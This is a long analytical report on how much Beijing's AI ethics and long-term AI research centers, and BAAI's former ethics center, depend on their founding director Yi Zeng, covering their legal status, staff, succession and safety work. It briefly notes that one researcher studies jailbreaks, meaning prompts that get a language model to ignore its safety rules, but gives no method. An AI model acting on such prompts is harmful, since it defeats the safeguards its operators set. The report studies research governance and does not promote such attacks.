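# How far Beijing's AI ethics and long-term AI centers depend on a few founding researchers

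## The centers, their hosts and what dependence on a founder means

Yi Zeng (曾毅, or Zeng Yi in Chinese order) is the founding director of two research centers in Beijing, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and the Center for Long-term AI. The International Research Center belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and studies the risks, ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. The Center for Long-term AI works on the technology's long-term risks and future.

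Zeng has also headed several other Beijing bodies. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, an undated biography from a British research programme, lists him as director of the International Research Center, director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment (the superalignment laboratory), founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and founding director of the Center for Long-term AI. Earlier biographies add an ethics center at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A reader of conference programmes could easily count these as five Beijing institutions working on AI ethics and safety, but they could also be counted as one senior scientist and a group of colleagues and students working under five names. The two counts lead to different expectations about what would happen if Zeng stopped, who can tell the centers what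 to write, and whose opinion a foreign government is hearing when one of them publishes.

Zeng, born in 1982, researches brain-inspired AI, which bases computing models on what neuroscientists know about how brains process information. According to *曾毅*, his entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, he joined the Institute of Automation in 2012 and rose from assistant researcher to full researcher. The entry has references up to October 2023, but the 35 papers it lists run only to 2019. They cover topics such as drones that avoid obstacles and robots that recognize themselves in a mirror, and none has "ethics" or "governance" in its title. Zeng also sits on several Chinese and United Nations advisory bodies. Other AI researchers share his name, so a paper by "Yi Zeng" can't be reliably attributed to him without checking the affiliation.

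### The Institute of Automation and BAAI

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation is a state institute that dates from 1956. Its accounts for 2023, *2023年度部门决算*, give its main field as intelligence science and technology, and one of its budget documents adds that it is the lead host of China's first school of AI. According to the institute's profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin, the government moved the whole institute into the space program under a new name in 1968, and the academy rebuilt it in 1970. The profile also lists 574 staff at the end of 2014 and 11 research departments. Those figures are old, but they show that an ethics center is one unit among many at the institute, which has already survived being moved out of the academy.

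BAAI is much younger. It opened on 14 November 2018, with the science minister and the mayor of Beijing present, according to Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, a Peking University news item. Accounts of who founded it differ slightly. Deng describes it as directed and supported by the city and Haidian district, while the Beijing Municipal Government says the city's science commission and the district launched it. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, names the science ministry and the city, backed by a coalition of academic and business leaders. In a profile on a Tsinghua University careers site, BAAI counts companies, universities and research institutes among its founding members. Elsewhere it calls itself a "private non-profit organization", but "private" describes its legal form and gives little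 indication of who controls it.

BAAI spread its early money widely. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported a plan to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, with more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) a year for each. BAAI has also changed presidents, though its first head, Peking University professor Huang Tiejun, stayed on in a senior post. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Huang as chairman and former president.

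### A center inside an institute, and an institution of its own

What a Chinese research body may do without approval depends mainly on whether it is a legal person, able to employ people, hold money and sign contracts in its own name. Xu, Ding and Liu (2025), in *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系*, an article on how China governs its research institutes, explain that the Chinese Academy of Sciences has two layers of legal persons, the academy itself and each institute under it. Laboratories, centers and research groups sit below the institutes. Where a body has no legal personality, Xu and colleagues write, its parent manages its people, money and property. Such a body is formally an organization but has no power of its own over hiring, pay and outside partnerships.

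The alternative is what Chinese officials call a "new-type research and development institution". The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) set out the model, and the contrast looks like this:

| | Center inside an academy institute | New-type institution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Normally none; the institute is the legal person | Independent legal person |
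| Money | Passes through the institute | Funders' investment, research projects, paid services, government purchases |
| Hiring | The institute controls posts and pay | Recruits openly and sets pay by the market |
| Choice of head | The academy chooses the institute's director; the rule for a center's director is unclear | The board selects the president or director |

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance probably fits the general case in the left-hand column. On its website, the center names the Institute of Automation as its host and sets out plans to compare the world's AI ethics principles, build governance platforms and develop technical models for ethical AI, but gives no founding date, budget or legal status. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of regulations, *政策规章*, includes trial measures from 2017 for units without legal personality, but neither the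 list nor the center's website shows who appoints a center's director. Presumably the institute's leadership does. The institutes themselves have regular turnover. Under rules that the Chinese Academy of Sciences Beijing Branch (2009) issued, an institute's Party committee serves five years and changes together with the management.

Real institutions can fall short of the model in the right-hand column. The ministry qualified its provisions on boards with "in principle" and let local governments adapt them. It also allowed whoever establishes such an institution to dissolve it, so independent legal standing gives an institution less protection from its sponsor than from neighboring institutions. University and institute staff may work part-time at these institutions under contract, so two legally separate institutions can share most of their staff.

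Xu and colleagues write that at some new-type institutions, board members do not represent the funders and insiders have too much control. Other boards consist of eminent academicians and university presidents who are too busy to govern. A founder could run such an institution as freely as any laboratory head runs a lab. Xu and colleagues judge BAAI more favorably. They class it as a private non-enterprise unit, a Chinese legal form for non-profits. Civil servants may not join the board of such a unit, so BAAI has a strategic guidance committee for strategy and major resources, as well as committees for academic matters and evaluation. The favorable judgment is probably an insider's, since a Xu Qiang headed Beijing's science commission when BAAI opened, and the article's lead author, also Xu Qiang, gives an email address at that commission.

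According to Beijing Normal University, one of its partners, Beijing-AISI is also a new-type institution, supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. The label does not establish how Beijing-AISI is registered or who sits on its board. In *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government counted ten such institutions and said they had stable support and more freedom over research directions and funds, but it named only the National Institute of Biological Sciences.

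### When the bodies appeared

Biographies of Zeng give better dates for some of these organizations than the organizations' own websites do. An entry with "by" gives the date of an early mention, so the organization may be older.

- 1956: the Institute of Automation.
- November 2018: BAAI.
- Around 2018–2020: BAAI's ethics center, with Zeng as director in Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, a think tank's biography of a fellow from those years.
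- By October 2023: the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, which TU Wien's *Yi Zeng* (undated) also places at the Institute of Automation under Zeng.
- By November 2024: the International Research Center, in Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi*, a speaker's biography.
- By November 2024: the Center for Long-term AI, in the same biography. It comes first among Zeng's titles in HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner* (undated), a profile from a Dutch think tank.
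- By November 2024: Beijing-AISI, again in the Paris biography.
- By April 2025: the superalignment laboratory, in Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025).

The website of BrainCog, Zeng's brain-inspired AI project, has two undated versions of his profile page, *Yi Zeng*. In one, his titles include founding director of BAAI's ethics center, here called the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development, but no post at the International Research Center. In the other, he is founding director of the International Research Center and has no BAAI title. The BAAI version is probably older, because it also lists him as deputy director of a center for brain-inspired intelligence, as the Berggruen biography does, while the other version matches the Paris biography. If so, one host replaced another in his titles while he continued to direct work on much the same subject.

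### Dependence, durability, independence and weight

Founder dependence is how much of its leadership, staff, money and reputation a center would lose if its founder left. Durability is whether the center would keep its staff, work and purpose after the founder left. The two are closely related, but a host can rescue a highly dependent center by appointing a new director and funding it. Independence is whether a center can choose its questions and publish unwelcome conclusions without permission from its host, funder, supervisor or director. Weight is the influence a center has in its own name, apart from its leader's influence.

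An invented example shows how an institute can be durable without being independent or influential. A hydrologist named Lin founds a river institute at a university with money from the regional water company, and ministers often telephone Lin for advice. When Lin retires, a deputy takes over and the staff and the grant stay, so the institute is durable. It is not independent, and was not under Lin either, because the water company reads every report before release and has twice stopped one. The ministers stop telephoning because they had wanted Lin's opinion, and the institute has little influence without Lin. It depended little on Lin for staff and money but very heavily for reputation.

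Zeng's position may have an ordinary explanation, and the list of titles may show little more than an energetic professor. Research groups everywhere form around one senior scientist. Xu and colleagues treat the principal investigator, a scientist who runs a group and manages its people, as the normal base of a Chinese institute. They add that when Germany's Max Planck Society evaluates plans in advance, it looks mainly at the choice of scientific leader. A young field also has few senior people, so the same person is asked repeatedly, and a new partner or funder may well want a new center with its name on it.

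I think that explanation is right as far as it goes.

 

A laboratory can close when its professor retires, and few people outside will notice. The loss is larger if outsiders have been treating a center as a lasting institution with positions of its own. Centers can also avoid depending so heavily on one person. Some Max Planck institutes have several directors, and Beijing's own brain research institute, a new-type institution, has tried joint directors.

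Five questions help to tell an ordinary research group from an institution that could stand without its founder:

- Who directs the body, and has anyone else ever done so? Dated staff pages are the best evidence. "Founding director" is a weak clue, since people keep that title after they stop running a place.
- Who could succeed the founder? A deputy with separate grants, publications and outside contacts is a stronger candidate than a former student who has published only with the director.
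- How far do the staff lists overlap? If the same few people appear at every body, one departure could weaken all of them at once. Overlap is no sign of wrongdoing, given that the ministry's rules allow part-time work.
- Does the body have its own legal standing and money? A registration, a working board and a separate budget would all count in its favor, though the sponsor may still be able to close it.
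- What happens when the founder leaves? This is the only direct test, and the answers to the other four are forecasts of it. The nearest things to a trial so far are the disappearance of BAAI from Zeng's titles and his appointment at Renmin University, which became public in reports of July 2026.

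## Who works at the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance

Most public information about the staff of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance comes from the *Team* page on its website. A copy from August 2026 lists 21 people: Zeng as director, five collaborating fellows, seven research fellows, seven student fellows and an academic secretary. It lists no deputy director or board. Elsewhere on the website, the center credits "scholars and organizations" in several countries with supporting it, but names no board or funder.

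Sixteen of the center's 21 people are in Beijing, and all 16 belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ten are at the Institute of Automation: Zeng, the seven research fellows, the secretary and a research intern. The other six are graduate students at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the academy's university, where Zeng is also a professor. The five collaborating fellows are all abroad, two in Britain and one each in Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa.

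The page also lists nobody in Beijing ranked between Zeng, a full professor, and the two assistant professors among the research fellows. Of the other five fellows, four are research engineers and one has no stated rank. Research engineers at Chinese institutes usually follow a technical career track, separate from that of the professors who lead groups and supervise doctoral students.

### How far to trust the page

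The page is undated, and some entries look old. It lists Vincent Müller, a philosopher who works on AI, at Eindhoven, but his main post has been at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg since 2022. It lists Dongcheng Zhao as an assistant professor at the Institute of Automation, but Zhao is now an associate professor at the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology. It also lists Jihang Wang as a master's candidate, a degree that normally takes two or three years in China, but Wang was already writing with Zeng in 2022, according to *Publications*, Zhao's list of papers.

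Zeng's own entry still lists him at the Institute of Automation, a month after the first reports of his appointment at Renmin University. He may have kept the old post, or the page may be out of date.

An entry is therefore good evidence that someone belonged to the center at some point, and weaker evidence that they still do. A missing name proves less, because the center clearly works with people the page doesn't list. The AGILE Index, which compares how countries govern AI, has 17 authors in its first edition of 2025, according to dblp's *Enmeng Lu*, one fellow's entry in a computer science bibliography. Seven of them are not on the team page.

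The true number of staff could differ from 21 by several people. It is more certain that the center has only one senior figure, Zeng, since a second one missing from the page would probably appear near the front of the author lists on the center's governance papers, where Zeng's name is now.

### The research fellows

This table gives the date of each research fellow's earliest joint work with Zeng that appears in Lu's bibliography, Zhao's list or a selection of Zeng's publications in BrainCog Lab's *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*. The dates show roughly how long each fellow has worked with Zeng, though the connection may be older.

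| Research fellow | Post on the team page | Earliest joint work | Subjects of the joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan Tang | Research engineer | 2014 | Models of neuron shape; governance index |
| Dongcheng Zhao | Assistant professor | 2016 | Brain-inspired networks; safety of language models |
| Enmeng Lu | Research engineer | 2018 | AI principles and governance; brain-inspired models |
| Cunqing Huangfu | None given | 2018 | AI principles; governance index |
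| Kang Sun | Assistant professor | 2020 | Facial recognition; ethics of brain-computer interfaces |
| Zizhe Ruan | Research engineer | 2022 | BrainCog software; training ethical AI models |
| Jinyu Fan | Research engineer | 2025 | Superalignment |

Enmeng Lu has the longest visible record on the center's subject. Lu helped draft the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, a code of conduct for AI research and use whose lead author was Zeng. The bibliography has 25 records for Lu between 2018 and 2025, all co-authored with Zeng. Five works appear twice, as a preprint and in published form, so there are about 20 separate works. Lu is not listed first on any of them.

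Dongcheng Zhao's list is longer, with 68 entries from 2016 to 2026, and Zeng is again a co-author on every one. Most are about spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do. Since 2024 Zhao has also worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Zhao is first author on five of the 68 and shares first authorship on about two dozen more. None of the entries is about law or public policy.

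Much less is known about Huangfu and Fan. Huangfu helped write a comparison of the world's AI principles in 2018 and co-authored both editions of the governance index in 2025, a connection of at least seven years. Huangfu's rank, training and full publication record could not be established. Fan's only paper in these lists is a 2025 essay on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human values, and Fan is listed last of its 16 authors. These records don't show that Fan has been in the group for long.

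Heads of laboratories in the natural sciences and engineering commonly put their names on every paper their group produces, which makes the complete overlap with Zeng less striking. Zeng's name comes last on 59 of Zhao's 68 papers, the usual place for the head of the group. Junior researchers probably did most of the work on those papers and could continue it under someone else.

On AI ethics and governance, by contrast, Zeng seems to be the main author as well as the head of the group. In Lu's bibliography, he is first author of the comparison of AI principles, a paper on responsible facial recognition, a declaration on brain-computer interfaces, a set of principles for living alongside AI, the superalignment essay and both editions of the index. He was also the lead author of the Beijing AI Principles and of a 2022 set of principles on AI and climate. The fellows may have written other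 governance papers without him, which these lists would mostly miss, but no fellow has a visible record of leading such work.

### Overlap with Zeng's laboratory

Zeng also directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab (BrainCog Lab) at the same institute, according to the lab's profile of him. The lab says it was founded in June 2013, about a year after he joined the institute. It aims to build general AI on principles taken from natural evolution and the human brain, and eventually "conscious living AI" for a society that humans and AI share.

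Three of the center's 16 people in Beijing are certainly or almost certainly members of this laboratory too: Zeng, Dongcheng Zhao and the student fellow Zhuoya Zhao. Dongcheng Zhao was a member at least until the recent move; the November 2025 profile *Dongcheng Zhao* lists a joint post at the lab and at the superalignment laboratory. The profile *Zhuoya Zhao* lists the student fellow as a doctoral candidate in the lab.

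Enmeng Lu, Zizhe Ruan, Aorigele Bao and Jihang Wang are probably members too. They co-wrote two long papers describing the lab's software and research programme. Such papers often credit a whole group, though they can also credit outside helpers. Counting these four would bring the total to seven of the 16.

Of the 15 people in Beijing who work under Zeng at the center, 13 have written at least one paper with him. The two exceptions are a research intern, Xuran Li, and the academic secretary, Na Dong, whose job would not normally involve writing papers.

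The lab and the center also share ideas. Both describe their goal as a "symbiotic" society of humans and AI, which is also the theme of a paper on principles for symbiosis by Zeng, Lu and Sun. The center's plan to build ethical AI models draws directly on the lab's brain research. In 2022 Hui Feng, Zeng and Lu published a computer model of empathy and applied it to a task in which an artificial agent rescues others. By 2024 lab members were presenting this line of work as a way to build altruistic and moral AI. An ethics center with separate staff might have asked whether modeling empathy is a sound route to safe AI at all, but here much the same group would be judging its own research programme.

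### Students and supervision

It is unclear how many students Zeng supervises. The center's team page lists seven student fellows but does not name their supervisors. One of them, Ammar Younas, is a lawyer and was Zeng's first doctoral student from abroad. Zeng's papers with Dongcheng Zhao have many other junior co-authors who are not on the page, so he probably supervises well over seven students.

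A supervisor in a Chinese graduate school typically approves the thesis topic, pays part of the student's living costs from research grants and decides when the thesis is ready for examination. The supervisor's recommendation also counts heavily when the student looks for a first job. Zeng's students have sometimes taken that job in his own group. Wang's profile, *Yuwei Wang*, describes a master's degree under Zeng in 2017, followed by work as a research engineer in his lab while studying for a doctorate. Dongcheng Zhao took a doctorate under Zeng and then became an assistant professor in his lab. Zeng is also a principal investigator at Zhao's new employer.

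Suppose a doctoral student working on the governance index thinks it scores one country too high. In a department with several professors, the student could take the objection to another of them, or change supervisors if the argument went badly. At the center, the director, Zeng, is the index's first author, the head of the lab and perhaps the student's supervisor. The research fellows could offer support, but their posts are probably in his group too. A generous director would welcome the objection, and there is no sign that Zeng has ever punished one. But the student has to speak before knowing how he will react, so saying nothing is safer.

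These records contain no published disagreement among the staff. Such disagreement would be useful evidence of independence, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, since research groups everywhere tend to settle their arguments before they publish.

### Who could succeed Zeng

The center has no announced successor to its director, and its page lists no deputy who would take over by default. If the Institute of Automation appoints the director, as seems likely, it could choose someone from the center, Zeng's laboratory or elsewhere.

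Lu has co-authored the center's governance work since 2018, knows it better than anyone else there, and could probably keep the index running. But a research engineer would be an unusual choice to head an academic center, and Lu has no visible publications without Zeng. Kang Sun has a more suitable rank and has written on ethics, but has fewer entries in these lists. Dongcheng Zhao has first-author papers and a national research grant in Zhao's own name, both signs of an independent career, but Zhao's expertise is technical and Zhao has already taken a post elsewhere.

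The laboratory has more senior people. Feifei Zhao, an associate professor there, researches networks that evolve and develop as brains do, with uses in drone swarms, according to the profile *Feifei Zhao*. Zhao was also the second author, after Zeng, of the superalignment essay and the first author of the 2024 work on moral agents. Qian Zhang, another associate professor, studies memory and consciousness and has taught neuroscience at the academy's university since 2019, according to the profile *Qian Zhang*. Neither is on the center's team page, and neither profile lists governance as a research interest.

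Feifei Zhao seems the most likely person to take over the laboratory's technical work, including its work on ethical AI. The governance side has no comparable candidate. An outsider could bring seniority and policy experience, but would lead a staff whose habits, projects and careers Zeng has shaped. The institute might also decide that a governance center makes little sense without him and leave the post empty. Nothing public indicates which it would prefer.

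### The fellows abroad

The five collaborating fellows are senior, unlike the Beijing staff. They are Müller, Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and Danit Gal of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They do not depend on Zeng for a salary or a degree, so they could criticize the center's work with little personal risk.

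The five fellows seem to play a small part in that work. Ruttkamp-Bloem and Lütge contributed to the 2022 principles on AI and climate, but none of the five co-wrote either edition of the governance index or any other paper in Lu's or Dongcheng Zhao's lists. Scholars from outside the center, such as Mark Findlay and Helen Meng, also contributed to the climate principles, so a fellowship was evidently not required. The fellows may also help in ways that bibliographies rarely record, such as commenting on drafts, speaking at events or making introductions. The center's joint China-UK venture is an obvious way for the two at Cambridge to do this.

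The center's website does not indicate that the fellows have a vote on its budget, research agenda or next director. They are best understood as a network of contacts, which is valuable for a Chinese center that wants to be heard abroad. Whether the center would keep those contacts without Zeng depends on whether the fellows also know Lu, Sun or Huangfu well enough to stay in touch. Huangfu and Sun have at least worked with two of the five fellows on the climate principles.

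### The advantages of a small team

A small team under one leader has advantages, and the center's record offers some evidence of them. In February 2025 Lu, Zeng and their colleagues released the first edition of the governance index as a preprint. The superalignment essay followed in April, a large collection of Chinese value rules for training language models in June, and the second edition of the index in July. Few committees of equals could agree on so much in six months. Because engineers and ethics researchers work in one group, they can also turn a proposal into working software without passing it between departments.

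The staff have also stayed. Lu and Huangfu were still writing with Zeng seven years after their first joint paper, and Tang was still doing so after more than ten, if the 2014 author is the same person. People who have worked with the director that long know how he thinks and need little instruction. Their long service also helps the center last, because several people know how to produce an index or run a dataset.

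While Zeng is there, these strengths help the center's output most. They do less for its independence, since a group may agree quickly partly because one person has the final word. They would help only partly if Zeng left. The institute would still have experienced staff who know how to compile the governance index, but it would need to find someone to decide what the index should measure and to defend the results in public.

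## The ethics center at the Beijing Academy of AI

Yi Zeng was already teaching and advising on AI ethics when BAAI opened in November 2018. That summer he had helped start a course on the philosophy and ethics of AI at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to an interview in a Chinese science journal (Jia 2020, *Yi Zeng: promoting good governance of artificial intelligence*). BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, an undated list of his outside posts, lists him as an adviser from 2018 to a Cambridge project on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). In February 2019 he joined the science ministry's committee on AI governance, according to Baidu Baike. None of his biographies explains how BAAI chose him, but probably few other scientists in Beijing had similar experience.

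Zeng kept his job at the Institute of Automation, which was evidently still his main one while he directed BAAI's ethics center. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a September 2019 paper on which he was lead author, lists his affiliations as the Institute, the BAAI center and a research center at Peking University, and gives his Institute email address. The other three authors, including Enmeng Lu, list only the Institute, not BAAI.

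In May 2019 BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, 15 short rules for AI research, use and governance. Zeng was the lead drafter. Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Institute of Automation and an industry alliance were among those that endorsed them that day. *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), published on TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, praised the principles for being published in English and for addressing superintelligence. But it criticized them for lacking concrete steps and called them hard to take seriously given China's mass surveillance.

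Press attention went to Zeng as well as to BAAI. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) quoted him as "BAAI director", although he directed only one of its centers. TechNode referred readers to Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a website he had started, for a full list of the world's statements on AI ethics.

### The center's work and staff

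The facial recognition paper gives some idea of how freely the center's director could write. Zeng and colleagues opposed facial and emotion recognition in classrooms, arguing that software may misread students' feelings and students might fake their expressions for the cameras. One of their examples was a demonstration product from Megvii, a large Chinese facial recognition company. In the 2020 interview Zeng named Megvii among Beijing's partners in building a data privacy platform, so the criticism evidently didn't rule out working together.

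The paper was more cautious about the state. China's education ministry was already planning to curb the classroom systems, so the paper was not opposing government policy. Its examples of police systems misidentifying people were British, and it did not discuss China's surveillance of ethnic minorities, which TechNode had raised as an objection to the Principles three months earlier.

The group also studied public opinion. BrainCog Lab lists a 2020 report on facial recognition and public health by Zeng, Lu, Kang Sun and Samuel Curtis, published in a BAAI survey series. Zeng described what is probably the same survey to Jia. He said people would accept having their data collected if companies and government departments kept it secure and showed it only to those who needed it.

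It is harder to establish who worked at the center. Apart from Zeng, only Yaqiong Yan has a personal profile that names a post there. The profile, *Yaqiong Yan*, is an undated page on a site for researchers and gives the post as manager. Lu and Sun wrote for BAAI and are now research fellows at the International Research Center, but they could have written for BAAI without being employed there. Curtis's employer at the time is unclear.

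The center may well have had other staff, but on this evidence its research came mostly from Zeng's group at the Institute of Automation, while BAAI provided a name, a public platform and some administration. BAAI probably provided money too, but none of these records gives a budget. This arrangement is cheap to set up and easy to end because the researchers already have jobs elsewhere.

### Three names

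Zeng's biographies give the BAAI center three different names:

- Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. This is the name in the Berggruen Institute biography and in a nearly identical one from Tsinghua University. Both include a World Economic Forum post that he held in 2018–2019 and the ministry committee he joined in 2019, so the text probably dates from 2019. TU Wien uses the same name in a biography from 2020 or later, which includes his UNESCO post.
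- Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety. Zeng used this name in the September 2019 paper. It is also in a biography from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate advances in science, again from 2020 or later.
- Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics organization, and LCFI, the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, both use this name, as do Yan's profile and the older of BrainCog's two profiles of Zeng.

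The third name is probably the latest. The Carnegie Council and LCFI biographies both credit Zeng with principles on AI for children, published in September 2020, and the biographies that use the other two names mention no work that late. But the names do not follow a clear chronological order. The TU Wien and GESDA biographies share most of their wording but give the center different names. Conference organizers often reuse old biographies, and Zeng's group may not have used the English name consistently.

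If the name with "Sustainable Development" came last, the center dropped "safety" from its name a few years before foreign researchers came to know BAAI partly for its work on safety.

### When Zeng stopped directing it

None of these biographies gives an end date, and a missing title is weak evidence that Zeng had left the post. The October 2020 interview introduces him without his BAAI post, but the slides for his talk the following month, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng 2020), list BAAI as one of his two affiliations. That is the last firm date for his affiliation. The Carnegie Council's biography accompanies an April 2021 podcast and omits a Chinese Academy of Sciences ethics committee that he began to chair that year, so he may well have held the BAAI post into 2021.

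By May 2023, at least one careful introduction of Zeng no longer mentioned his BAAI title. Shen (沈, 2023), who interviewed him for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, described him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation and director of an AI ethics and governance center, apparently the Institute's own. The interview predates the first clear mention of the International Research Center under its full name, in November 2024. The Singapore Conference on AI also left BAAI out of his biography in April 2025, as did Peking University's Yenching Academy when it introduced one of his lectures that November (*Zeng Yi*, 2025).

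The best evidence is the contributor list in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which is arranged by organization. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international body whose AI safety program Zeng co-leads. BAAI's entry names only Bu Yuyan. Zeng is listed with Lu, Jinyu Fan and Cunqing Huangfu under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing-AISI and the superalignment laboratory. It would be odd to leave BAAI's ethics director out of BAAI's entry. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Zeng under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI.

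Zeng's directorship therefore most likely ended between 2021 and 2023, and almost certainly before November 2025. It is unclear whether he resigned, or whether BAAI closed the center, merged it into another group or found a new director. If BAAI did find a new director, one of Zeng's centers continued after he stopped leading it.

### Safety at BAAI under other people

BAAI's interest in the risks of AI did not begin with Zeng. Logogram traces the views of Huang Tiejun, BAAI's first head, from an article he published in 2015, three years before BAAI existed. The article was about machines that could match or surpass the human brain. Huang was hopeful about such a "superbrain" but admitted that it might be a devil rather than an angel. In 2021 he and six other researchers published a paper on the dangers of AGI, which they attributed to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware,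 and uncontrollable machine consciousness.

Logogram criticizes parts of that paper. Huang and his co-authors propose evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, as a practical way to give AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and turn to copying a whole human brain instead. Still, the paper was one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, and it came out at about the time Zeng's center was working under the name of sustainable development.

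Huang and Zeng both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Huang later emphasized defense more. In a mid-2025 interview, he compared AI to a spear and said people worried about its sharpness should build stronger shields and leave the spear alone. He has also called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen.

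The other senior figure is Zhang Hongjiang, who was BAAI's chairman by October 2019, when he presided over the opening of its first big conference, as Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported. Huang has since become chairman. Both men have spoken publicly about extreme risks from AI, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. BAAI has therefore had two chairmen who take the subject seriously, which is more support than a single center director can give.

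Interest from BAAI's leaders doesn't guarantee much safety research. IAPS, apparently writing in late 2024, found some technical safety work at BAAI but recommended it to foreign institutes mainly as a partner for international cooperation. Logogram is more critical, writing that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", despite its chairman's interest in investing in defenses. Both compare BAAI, directly or by implication, with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does far more safety research than most Chinese institutes. BAAI could do much less than that laboratory and still do more than a small ethics center could.

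The international work is more visible. BAAI's annual conferences in 2023 and 2024 each had a forum on AI safety, where Chinese scientists spoke alongside foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna. BAAI was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists mainly from China and the West. The first three meetings, in 2023 and 2024, all ended in joint statements calling for countries to cooperate against severe risks. BAAI now belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network China set up in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

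The dialogues would probably continue without BAAI. Their four initiators were Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, according to the university's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in 2025 and a fifth in London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, organized the London meeting with an Oxford institute. The scientists there issued a declaration warning that groups with little technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It is unclear what BAAI contributed to the London meeting.

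BAAI's technical work has had its own leader, Yaodong Yang. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a biography of a 2024–2025 fellow, describes him as BAAI's chief scientist for the safety of large language models and an assistant professor at Peking University. He researches how to align AI with human values and has led such work on several Chinese models, including Baichuan 2. Yang works on the behavior of the large models that BAAI and others build, whereas Zeng's technical research is mostly on brain-inspired networks.

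### What stayed and what left

BAAI could keep working on AI risk after Zeng left because it had city funding, a large conference and leaders who already cared about the subject. The International Research Center has no second senior figure in Beijing, so it would find it harder to continue without its current one.

The work that continued at BAAI differed somewhat from that of Zeng's center. The center's known output was principles, a public opinion survey, and positions on matters such as children and classrooms. The later work that IAPS and Logogram describe is about the safety of large models and the risk of losing control of them. Both were looking for safety work, so they could have missed ethics projects that continued quietly. The two agendas also overlap, since the 2019 Principles already called for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But a forum on superintelligence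 is not an obvious replacement for the center's work on facial recognition.

Zeng's projects seem to have gone with him. At BAAI he led Linking AI Principles and AI Governance Online, a platform he hoped would offer anyone ethical evaluation and training. Both kinds of work are now among the International Research Center's plans. That center's website also hosts the text of the Beijing AI Principles, and its *Media coverage* page lists an *MIT Technology Review* article, published within a week of their release, on why Beijing suddenly cared about AI ethics. BAAI still gets credit there for leading the release. Even so, a foreign reader looking for the Principles today could easily think they were the work of the Institute of Automation's center, which is some evidence that the reputation followed the founder.

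BAAI is therefore a fairly mild test of founder dependence. Zeng was a part-time director, and his salary, laboratory and closest colleagues were at the Institute throughout, so BAAI may have lost little more than his attention. The Institute would lose much more if he left it.

BAAI's safety work has also had some overlap with Zeng's. Yang co-wrote the April 2025 superalignment essay by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. It lists his affiliations as Peking University, the superalignment laboratory and Beijing-AISI, but not BAAI. He may have left BAAI by then, or not listed it. He is also executive director of a university center on AI safety and governance, according to Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences*. For its large-model safety research, BAAI therefore turned to another scientist with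 a university post and a place in Zeng's newer institutions, and it could lose him in much the same way.

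## The Center for Long-term AI and the networks under the same director

Zeng's other centers belonged to the Institute of Automation or BAAI, but his biographies and papers name no parent organization for the Center for Long-term AI. It existed by 22 November 2023, when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times introduced him as its director in *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023). It is unclear when the center began, who funds it, or whether it is a registered organization or just a name that some researchers use.

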